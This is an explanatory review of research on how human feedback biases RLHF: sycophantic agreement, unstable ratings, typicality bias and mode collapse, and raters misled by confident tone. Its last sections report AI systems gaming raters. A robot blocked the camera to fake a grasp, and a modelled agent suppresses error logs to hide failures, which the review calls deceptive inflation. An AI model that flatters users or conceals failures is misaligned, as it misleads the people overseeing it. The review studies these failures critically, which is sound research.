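Besides HH-RLHF, the researchers used Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter prompts and vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

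| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement when the user's claim was valid, which supports the objection. Some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF was therefore probably legitimate. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred responses that challenged the user.

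Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had the judge flag every response that failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The preferred response was more likely to have this fault, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They interpret these gaps as evidence against the simple view that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

The gaps are small partly because, in at least 80% of pairs, the judge flagged both responses or neither for unwarranted agreement. In the remaining pairs, where only one response was flagged, raters chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. These figures don't adjust for tone, length or other qualities, which may explain part of the raters' lean towards unwarranted agreement in the first two datasets.

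The labels are also uncertain. When three AI judges graded the same responses, one flagged 31% of them for inappropriate agreement and another flagged 42%. But with any of the three judges' labels, raters preferred the more agreeable response on average in every dataset.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to associate agreement in general with reward. The model could then agree with false claims too. A developer who checked every label might find no errors.

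Bias is harder to identify in questions of value, because there may be no correct answer to compare the rating with. Raters for Community Alignment were instructed to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", according to the instructions reproduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Such a dataset is meant to record ratings that agree with the rater's own views. That agreement becomes a bias only if a developer uses one person's values to train a model that serves someone with different ones. For instance, a strict parent's preference for strict advice is weak evidence of what a more lenient parent needs.

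Users' views could help distinguish sycophancy from acceptable agreement, but researchers have mostly not asked for them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and finds that current work does not evaluate how people perceive it. A response that an AI judge marks as flattery might strike the user as ordinary politeness, or the reverse.

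### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

In a second study, Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem of legitimate agreement by using only beliefs they considered false. They collected 266 misconceptions, including the claim about sugar and hyperactivity. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and about 50 from a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment.

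The researchers compared three kinds of response. A bare correction was a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right." An explained correction said why the user was wrong. A sycophantic response argued persuasively that the user was right. To make the sycophantic responses as convincing as possible, the researchers told a version of Claude to deceive people, sampled 4,096 attempts for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They don't describe selecting the explained corrections this way.

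The reward model used to train Claude 2, which learned partly from human choices, preferred the sycophantic response to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that it favors agreement, because the sycophantic response was a full paragraph and the bare correction was one unhelpful sentence. The explained correction is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually preferred it to the sycophantic response. On the hardest of eight difficulty levels, however, it still preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

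Each level has only about 33 misconceptions, so the 45% has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. The difficulty scale is also rough. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave each of being true, which was below 1% for 76% of them. Most of the ranking therefore reflects small differences between claims Claude 2 rated as almost certainly false, not how many people believe them. The researchers also warn that a few of the statements may be true.

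Crowdworkers compared the sycophantic response with the explained correction and chose the better one. Five workers judged each pair, making 1,330 choices in all, and they were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These workers were not the users who stated the misconceptions, and the study recorded only their choices, not what they believed. A worker who chose the false answer may have already believed it, found the argument convincing or wanted to support the user, so the test can't estimate self-agreement. But it shows that people judging someone else's question sometimes choose a well-argued falsehood, so using independent raters won't eliminate the problem. Asking the workers whether each claim was true before they saw the responses would have shown how much their existing beliefs contributed.

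### Evidence on raters' own beliefs

There is little direct evidence that raters' factual, political or moral beliefs predict their ratings of AI responses. The closest recent study, *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), used a different task. People with different political affiliations labelled readers' comments on LGBTQ+ news, partly according to whether they were "hope speech", which is roughly the opposite of hate speech. The labels varied with the raters' politics and identity. Cohen's kappa for agreement between LGBTQ+ raters and other raters was 0.449, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

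The researchers then trained separate models on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The models agreed with one another more than the human groups had, but political differences remained. Models not trained on these labels matched the Democrats and independents about equally well and the Republicans less well. A group's outlook can therefore carry over from its labels into a model, at least when the model is trained on that group's labels alone.

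The study doesn't give an effect size for self-agreement in RLHF. Political affiliation is a stand-in for belief, and people in different groups may understand a term like "hope speech" differently. A kappa of 0.449 could reflect the difficulty of the task, unless agreement within groups is much higher. Labelling a comment also differs from choosing between two answers to a user's question.

An experiment could measure self-agreement more directly. Researchers could ask raters whether they believe a set of claims, then have them compare responses that affirm or deny those claims, using prompts that don't include a user's opinion. To test whether belief affects preference, they could first show a random half of the raters good evidence on each claim. The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues had a similar design, but it changed raters' beliefs about the car's ability rather than about a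 disputed fact.

### Raters who label answers to their own prompts

Self-agreement should matter most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses, because a user who states a misconception usually believes it, while an independent rater may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that letting people rate answers to their own prompts, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than using independent raters.

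The choice of raters can reverse which response gets the higher reward. Suppose one person in five holds a misconception. Believers choose a response that agrees with it over one that corrects it 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If independent raters compare the responses, the agreeing one gets 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% of the votes. If the believers who wrote the prompts do the rating, it gets 70%. Under Bradley–Terry, its reward is 0.49 below the correction's with independent raters and 0.85 above it with the believers.

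Independent raters help less when a misconception is popular. If four in five people hold the belief, the response that agrees with it still gets 62% of independent raters' votes. The calculation also assumes that people who write prompts mean what they say, but paid workers may invent a question or state an opinion just to see what the model does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF workers as playing a simulated user.

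Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture, and no one appears to have published a direct test. The three datasets in the table offer only weak evidence. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters judged answers to their own prompts and showed a clear preference for agreement. Community Alignment mixes raters' own prompts with prompts written in advance, and its raters showed a much smaller preference for agreement. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, raters, topics and number of responses, and any of these could explain the gap.

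Community Alignment could support a better comparison, because its 3,603 raters first judged responses to preset prompts and then wrote prompts of their own. If the conjecture is right, the same people should have favoured agreement more in the second stage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues break down their results by language and country, but not by stage. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the topics change and the raters' own prompts always come last. A better-controlled experiment would collect prompts from users, then randomly assign either the prompt's author or someone else to judge each pair of responses.

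People who write their own prompts don't always want agreement. On Chatbot Arena, voters favoured the more agreeable response to valid claims by 21.8 points when the prompt discouraged disagreement, but by only 13.4 points when it welcomed disagreement. When the claim was invalid and the prompt welcomed disagreement, they favoured the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. This suggests that some people who hold a false belief will reward a correction if they are open to one. However, raters in the other two datasets still slightly favoured agreement with invalid claims in these prompts.

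Unlike independent raters, prompt authors also know what they were trying to ask and which details of their situation matter. Replacing them with independent raters could reduce votes for responses that agree with the rater's false beliefs, but it could also make other ratings less accurate. An experiment on author-coupled labelling would have to measure both effects.

### Preferences made up on the spot

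Explaining a rating by self-agreement or support for the user assumes that the rater has a reason for preferring one response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings have no stable preference behind them. They draw on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later work found that people often form a preference when asked for one, using whatever stands out at the time. For example, people make different choices about the same medical treatment when its results are given as a 90% survival rate than when they are given as a 10% death rate.

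Agreement could be one of the things that stand out to a rater with no settled view, because it is easier to see whether a response sides with the user than to check its reasoning. If so, both forms of agreement bias would be strongest on unfamiliar or value-laden questions. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this, but they found many unstable ratings.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses, researchers found 44 cases where someone had given an identical response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and that 14 involved a preference made up on the spot. Because they picked these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall.

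They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the 281 paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Their most striking result is that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

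$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts scored by the same rater}}$$

A rater with a ratio well below 1 scores prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so removing the less consistent raters pushed verdicts towards "harmful". In simulations with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the consistent raters took part and for 11 when only the inconsistent ones did.

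The ratio is a questionable measure of whether someone has a real preference. A theme can include both mild and severe requests, and a careful rater should score them differently. That rater gets a higher ratio than someone who gives every prompt about weapons a 90. The filter may therefore have removed some of the more discerning raters, whose lower scores may have been right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

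The 18.6% comes from harm scores for single prompts, so it isn't an error rate for the comparisons used in RLHF. The researchers accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier, and that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. They also found no meaningful relationship between raters' politics and their inconsistency. This isn't evidence against raters favouring answers that match their beliefs, because conservatives and liberals could be equally consistent while favouring different answers.

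Defenders of current practice can reply that unstable choices still carry information. If someone prefers a response 75% of the time, a reward model can treat that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the choices vary because the person weighs real considerations differently. They worry that the statistical model would treat a meaningless choice, or one caused by the wording of a question, as the same kind of evidence.

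In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Developers lose this difference when they record both simply as wins, so the study used only the stronger preferences to test its models.

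Keeping only strong or repeatable preferences would remove many arbitrary labels, but it wouldn't remove raters' preference for answers that match their beliefs. Someone who firmly believes that sugar makes children hyperactive will probably reject an answer that corrects this belief just as strongly three days later, and so will pass any consistency check.

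## Preference for answers that look familiar

Typicality bias is a preference for the more familiar and predictable of two equally good answers. For example, a rater with no opinion on whether sugar makes children hyperactive still has to choose between two responses about it, and the bias favors whichever reads more like text the rater has seen before. This is harmless in a single comparison, because either answer would serve the user well, but it becomes harmful when a model trained on thousands of such choices keeps giving the same few answers.

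### Why familiar text seems better

Psychologists have found several reasons to expect this bias. *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965) reviewed evidence, including experiments with nonsense words, that simply encountering a thing repeatedly makes people like it more. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 students read statements that placed a city in a country, and more often judged a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mandler and by Meyers-Levy and Tybout for schema congruity theory, which predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits their existing mental models.

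The effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and a rater comparing two essays has much more to judge by than the colour of the type. Raters can also have good reasons to choose conventional text. An employer can read a covering letter faster if it follows the usual format, so its familiarity is part of its true utility. To show a bias, researchers have to find that raters favour familiar text more than its usefulness to the user justifies.

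### The typicality model and its test

*Verbalized Sampling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the bias with a simple formula. In the notation used here, it is

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $u$ is the true utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term contains the probability that a base model assigns to the response. A base model has only learned to continue text from a huge collection of writing, so a high probability means the response is typical of that writing. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher.

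Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score and checked whether the more typical response had the higher helpfulness score. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of the higher score, compared with 50% for equally typical responses. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

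The main weakness of the test is that two equally correct responses can differ in quality. One may be clearer, more complete or better organised, and a base model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. Raters who prefer it would then be rewarding quality, but the formula would count their preference as bias. The test could also underestimate the bias, because the correctness scores come from people too. If familiar text seems truer to them, matching the pairs on correctness removes part of the bias that the test is meant to measure.

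Zhang and colleagues also used four preference datasets to check how often five base models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. The models did so for 52% to 62% of pairs, with the lowest figures for summaries that people had compared. This check doesn't adjust for quality, so it shows only that preferred text tends to be more predictable. GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets, and its choices showed the same tendency, so an AI judge may share the bias.

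### How training sharpens the preference

The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. If the starting policy is the base model, putting the typicality formula in place of $r$ gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta u(x,y)}\, e^{\alpha\beta \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta u(x,y)}$$

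The noise term cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. Without typicality bias, the exponent is 1, and two equally good answers keep their original relative probabilities. Any positive $\alpha$ raises the exponent above 1, which makes the answer that was already more common even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the base model produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4$, the exponent is 3. Since 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064, the trained model produces the more typical joke 0.216 / 0.280 = 77% of the time. Stronger optimization widens the gap.

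| Optimisation strength β | Exponent (α = 0.5) | More typical joke | Less typical joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 6 | 92% | 8% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically use penalty weights that correspond to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. At 100, the model would almost never produce the less typical joke.

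The 0.5 in this example is close to the HelpSteer estimates but is in different units. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the test used the average per token. For a 200-token response, an estimate of 0.57 per token becomes 0.57 / 200, or about 0.003, for the whole response, which gives an exponent of 1.03 at $\beta = 10$. The measured bias can still matter because probabilities of long responses differ enormously. In the HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation of typicality corresponded to a reward gap of about 0.35. At $\beta = 10$, training with that gap multiplies the ratio of the more typical response's probability to its rival's by about 33.

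The value of $\alpha$ also depends on the rating scale. The HelpSteer estimates are in log-odds of getting the higher score. If a developer halves every reward, $\alpha$ halves too, and the developer needs twice the $\beta$ to produce the same policy. Careless raters also lower the estimate, because random choices pull the odds towards even. Differences in $\alpha$ between datasets are therefore weak evidence of which raters are more biased, unless the scales and the amount of noise match.

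### Mode collapse

Over time, this sharpening leads to mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few responses to a prompt that has many good ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked for a joke about coffee five separate times and always answered with the same pun about a cup that got "mugged".

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. Two finished models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model had as much variety as about seven entirely different stories, while 16 from either finished model had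 as much as about 2.6.

An AI judge nevertheless preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished models also used a wider vocabulary, so it was their plots that were alike. A rater who sees two stories at a time could reward each one for good reasons without noticing that the stories as a whole were becoming more alike.

Character names make the repetition easy to count. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages. Two characters drawn at random from the same model's ordinary output shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model used only 14 names equally often. Elara and Elias were among the most common names. When the researchers banned the most common names, the models overused other names instead.

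Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. On tasks with checkable results, Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers. Correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. The two kinds of loss can't be separated this way for stories or advice, which have no answer key.

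### Recovering variety with a prompt

Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several responses at once, each with a probability. For instance, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is, instead of asking for a joke five times. The method requires no further training. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests produce.

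The table compares it with asking for a plain list. The main figures are automatic scores from 0 to 100 for difference in meaning, averaged across models. The figures in brackets are people's ratings of how different two outputs from one model were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
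| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Asking for a list accounted for more than half of the improvement in the automatic scores, and nearly 90% for jokes. People noticed almost no extra variety in stories from the plain list, but they did notice it when the model gave probabilities. An AI judge rated quality slightly lower, by 0.9 points out of 100 for poems, 1.2 for jokes and 2.8 for stories.

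Asking for a list can recover variety because training makes the most probable responses to each prompt even more probable, and a whole list counts as one response. A collapsed model gives the most probable joke when a user asks for one, and the most probable list when the user asks for five. That list will typically contain different jokes, so even a model that returned the same list every time would offer five jokes instead of one.

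The probabilities can, in principle, recover how common each answer originally was. In the example of the two jokes, a fully collapsed model always tells the first. If it lists both and the user picks one at random, each has a 50% chance. If it correctly gives their probabilities as 60% and 40% and the user picks with those probabilities, each joke comes up as often as it originally did. *Verbalized Sampling* includes a proof of this for a model that gives accurate probabilities and lists every possible answer. In practice, the model lists about five answers, and its probabilities may be wrong.

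Tests by other researchers support asking a model for many answers at once, but they don't always show a need for probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared ways to measure how a model would spread its choices over about 300 airports. Asking repeatedly for one destination gave hardly any spread, while asking for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities, while a small Llama model reached 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

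Mozo Quesada and colleagues reduced the repetition of character names by 89% by having models write a story with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. Keeping a running count of names already used, and penalising those names, brought the reduction to 95%. The count helps because a single request contains no record of what the model wrote for other users.

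Zhang and colleagues estimate that prompting with verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that replacing some of a trained network's layers with the original layers from before its later training added variety even on top of verbalized sampling. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the collapse through changes at the time of use alone. They tested this by stopping a model from reasoning before it answered, which recovered almost no variety. They didn't try asking for several answers at once, so their result doesn't contradict the gains in the table.

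### Rival explanations for the lost variety

Typicality bias is not the only possible cause of mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response $y$ to $y'$, the ideal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi^{*}(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

If 80% of raters prefer $y$, and the two responses start out equally likely, a $\beta$ of 10 makes $y$ about a million times as likely as $y'$. This happens even if the raters have no preference for familiar text. Slocum and colleagues object that the penalty uses one number to control both how varied the policy is and how close it stays to the starting policy. In their experiments, giving each its own weight increased variety with less damage to quality than raising the temperature, which makes unlikely next words more likely.

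*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the penalty as limiting collapse. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because in the equation above a heavier penalty means a smaller $\beta$ and so less collapse. Slocum and colleagues are therefore criticising a penalty that is too weak to preserve variety at the settings developers choose.

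Exact ties would distinguish these accounts from typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged at any $\beta$. The two equally funny jokes would stay at 60% and 40%, whereas typicality bias makes their rewards unequal and moves them to 77% and 23%. But real votes are rarely exactly even, and at a $\beta$ of 10 even a 52–48 preference turns an equal pair into 69% and 31%. The more useful test is therefore which answer gains probability. Typicality bias favours the answer that was already more common, while the training objective on its own amplifies whichever answer raters prefer, including an unusual one.

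A model can also lose variety before anyone compares responses, during supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate sample answers. Karouzos and colleagues tracked the change at each stage for three versions of Olmo 3, in percentage points of the base model's variety. The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
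|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating answers from two other models. Ratings of its own responses can't have caused that loss, although the two models may have passed on habits from their own training. The losses of variety under DPO don't measure human taste either, because GPT models judged some of the pairs. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

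Imitation can also increase variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four models on people's answers to social surveys. Before training, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the people did. With enough human answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers, and training made them less varied. This suggests that the effect of supervised fine-tuning on variety depends on whose answers the model imitates and how many.

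Varying the amount of data could help separate the causes, because errors from having too few examples shrink as the developer adds more, while a bias shared by raters remains. A more direct experiment would train several copies of one base model on the same imitation data, then train them further at the same $\beta$. Some would learn from the original comparisons, and others from comparisons weighted so that typical text had no advantage among answers of equal quality. If the second group's answers stayed more varied, typicality bias would explain the difference. Repeating this at several values of $\beta$ would show whether the gap grows as the exponent $1 + \alpha\beta$ predicts.

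None of these studies ran that experiment. Zhang and colleagues say that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse, but their evidence shows only that the bias probably exists and would contribute. The success of verbalized sampling doesn't establish a central role either, since asking for a list would help whatever had caused the collapse. For now, it is reasonable to treat typicality bias as one of several causes, with an unknown share of the effect.

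### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters also have expectations about how a knowledgeable answer sounds, and a confident tone can make them less likely to notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses' quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

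The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in general, and they missed more when the response was assertive. They also thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This comparison excludes refusals, which the instruction to be cautious had made much more common.

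Expecting experts to sound confident isn't unreasonable, since in ordinary life a person's tone may be some evidence of what they know. In this study, that expectation moved the crowdworkers' error counts away from the researchers' counts, which makes it a bias if the researchers were right. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also deserve more confidence, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the tone raised the scores. But factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did, so when a rater overlooked an error, little else offset the appeal of a confident answer. The result also fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that an authoritative tone was among the stronger predictors of which response people chose.

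Hosking and colleagues suspected that RLHF makes models more assertive than their quality justifies. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The two models differed in size, developer and training data, so this is weak evidence about RLHF. All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between crowdworkers and experts using newer models. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters could rely more on tone, but this is untested.

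## Beliefs about what the rater cannot see

In some tasks, raters can't see everything they need to judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that raters were training to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. Raters couldn't see the gap between the hand and the object, so they assumed the two were touching and rewarded the robot.

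Raters assumed that a hand that seemed to close on a ball had hold of it, which is usually true. Training made this assumption unreliable by producing a movement that looked like a grasp but was easier to learn. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

Raters also cannot see much of what a chat assistant does. Lang, Foote and colleagues point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that ChatGPT's users give answers a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the system has read. The paper models mathematically what RLHF learns from such ratings.

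### What training maximises

An agent passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s} = s_0, \ldots, s_T$. Each state is a complete description of the situation, including anything hidden from the rater. The true value of the sequence, its return, is

$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)$$

where $R(s_t)$ is how good the state at step $t$ really is by the rater's own values, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

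The agent acts on the full states, but the rater sees only the observations $\vec{o} = O(\vec{s})$, where the function $O$ picks out the visible part of each state. Several state sequences can produce the same observations, so the rater has to guess. The belief $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability the rater gives to $\vec{s}$ after seeing $\vec{o}$. The observations then look as good as the average return under that belief:

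$$\bar{G}(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}), \qquad P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\bar{G}(\vec{o}) - \bar{G}(\vec{o}\,')]\big)$$

The second formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, where $\kappa$ measures how consistently the rater picks the option that looks better. The belief $B$ need not be accurate. It can depend on what the rater thinks of the agent's ability, because a rater who considers the agent careless will suspect more hidden failures.

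Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it credits the full sequence with the value that its visible part seemed to have. A policy $\pi$ therefore has two scores:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim \pi}\big[G(\vec{s})\big], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s} \sim \pi}\big[\bar{G}(O(\vec{s}))\big]$$

$J$ is the policy's average true return, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average return the rater believes it earns. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. This requires a reward model flexible enough to reproduce every apparent value, which a sum of per-state rewards sometimes can't do.

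### A hidden installation failure

In one example, an agent installs software while the rater reads the log. The agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. It can try with normal logging, try with error messages suppressed, or stop. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not error messages are suppressed.

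Stopping after installing the driver is worth 1, and installing both packages is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the return is −4 when the log contains the error and −5 when the agent has suppressed it, because the rater dislikes concealment. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

If the log confirms the driver but contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped or it hid a failure. A rater who thinks these are equally likely will value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The same rater values a log that shows an error at −4. Suppressing the error therefore raises the rater's estimate of a failed run by 2 while lowering the run's true value by 1.

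| What the agent does | True return, $J$ | Return the rater believes in, $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the policy that suppresses errors, although normal logging has the higher true return. This happens even though the rater suspects a hidden failure half the time. If the rater suspects one with probability $q$, they expect a return of $1 - 6q$ from a silent log, which is higher than the −4 for an honest error message unless $q$ is above 83%. The threshold falls if the rater minds concealment more. If a hidden failure were worth −24 instead of −5, honest logging would look better whenever $q$ was above 20%.

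### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes about a sequence with two quantities:

$$E^{+}(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; \bar{G}(O(\vec{s})) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^{-}(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - \bar{G}(O(\vec{s}))\big)$$

$E^{+}$ is how much the rater overestimates the sequence, and $E^{-}$ is how much they underestimate it. A bar over either symbol means its average over everything a policy does.

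A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar{E}^{+}$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy. It looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. The policy that suppresses errors qualifies, because the rater overestimates it by 1.5 on average and gets normal logging exactly right. The definition concerns the effect on the rater and does not require the agent to intend anything.

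A policy shows overjustification if, compared with the best policy, the rater underestimates it less (lower $\bar{E}^{-}$) but it performs worse (lower $J$). Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work. The adviser learns more about what the student did, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

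They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof uses the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Replacing the truly best policy with the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side rises. The right side can rise only if $\bar{E}^{+}$ increases (deceptive inflation) or $\bar{E}^{-}$ decreases (overjustification). The theorem assumes that a given state always looks the same to the rater.

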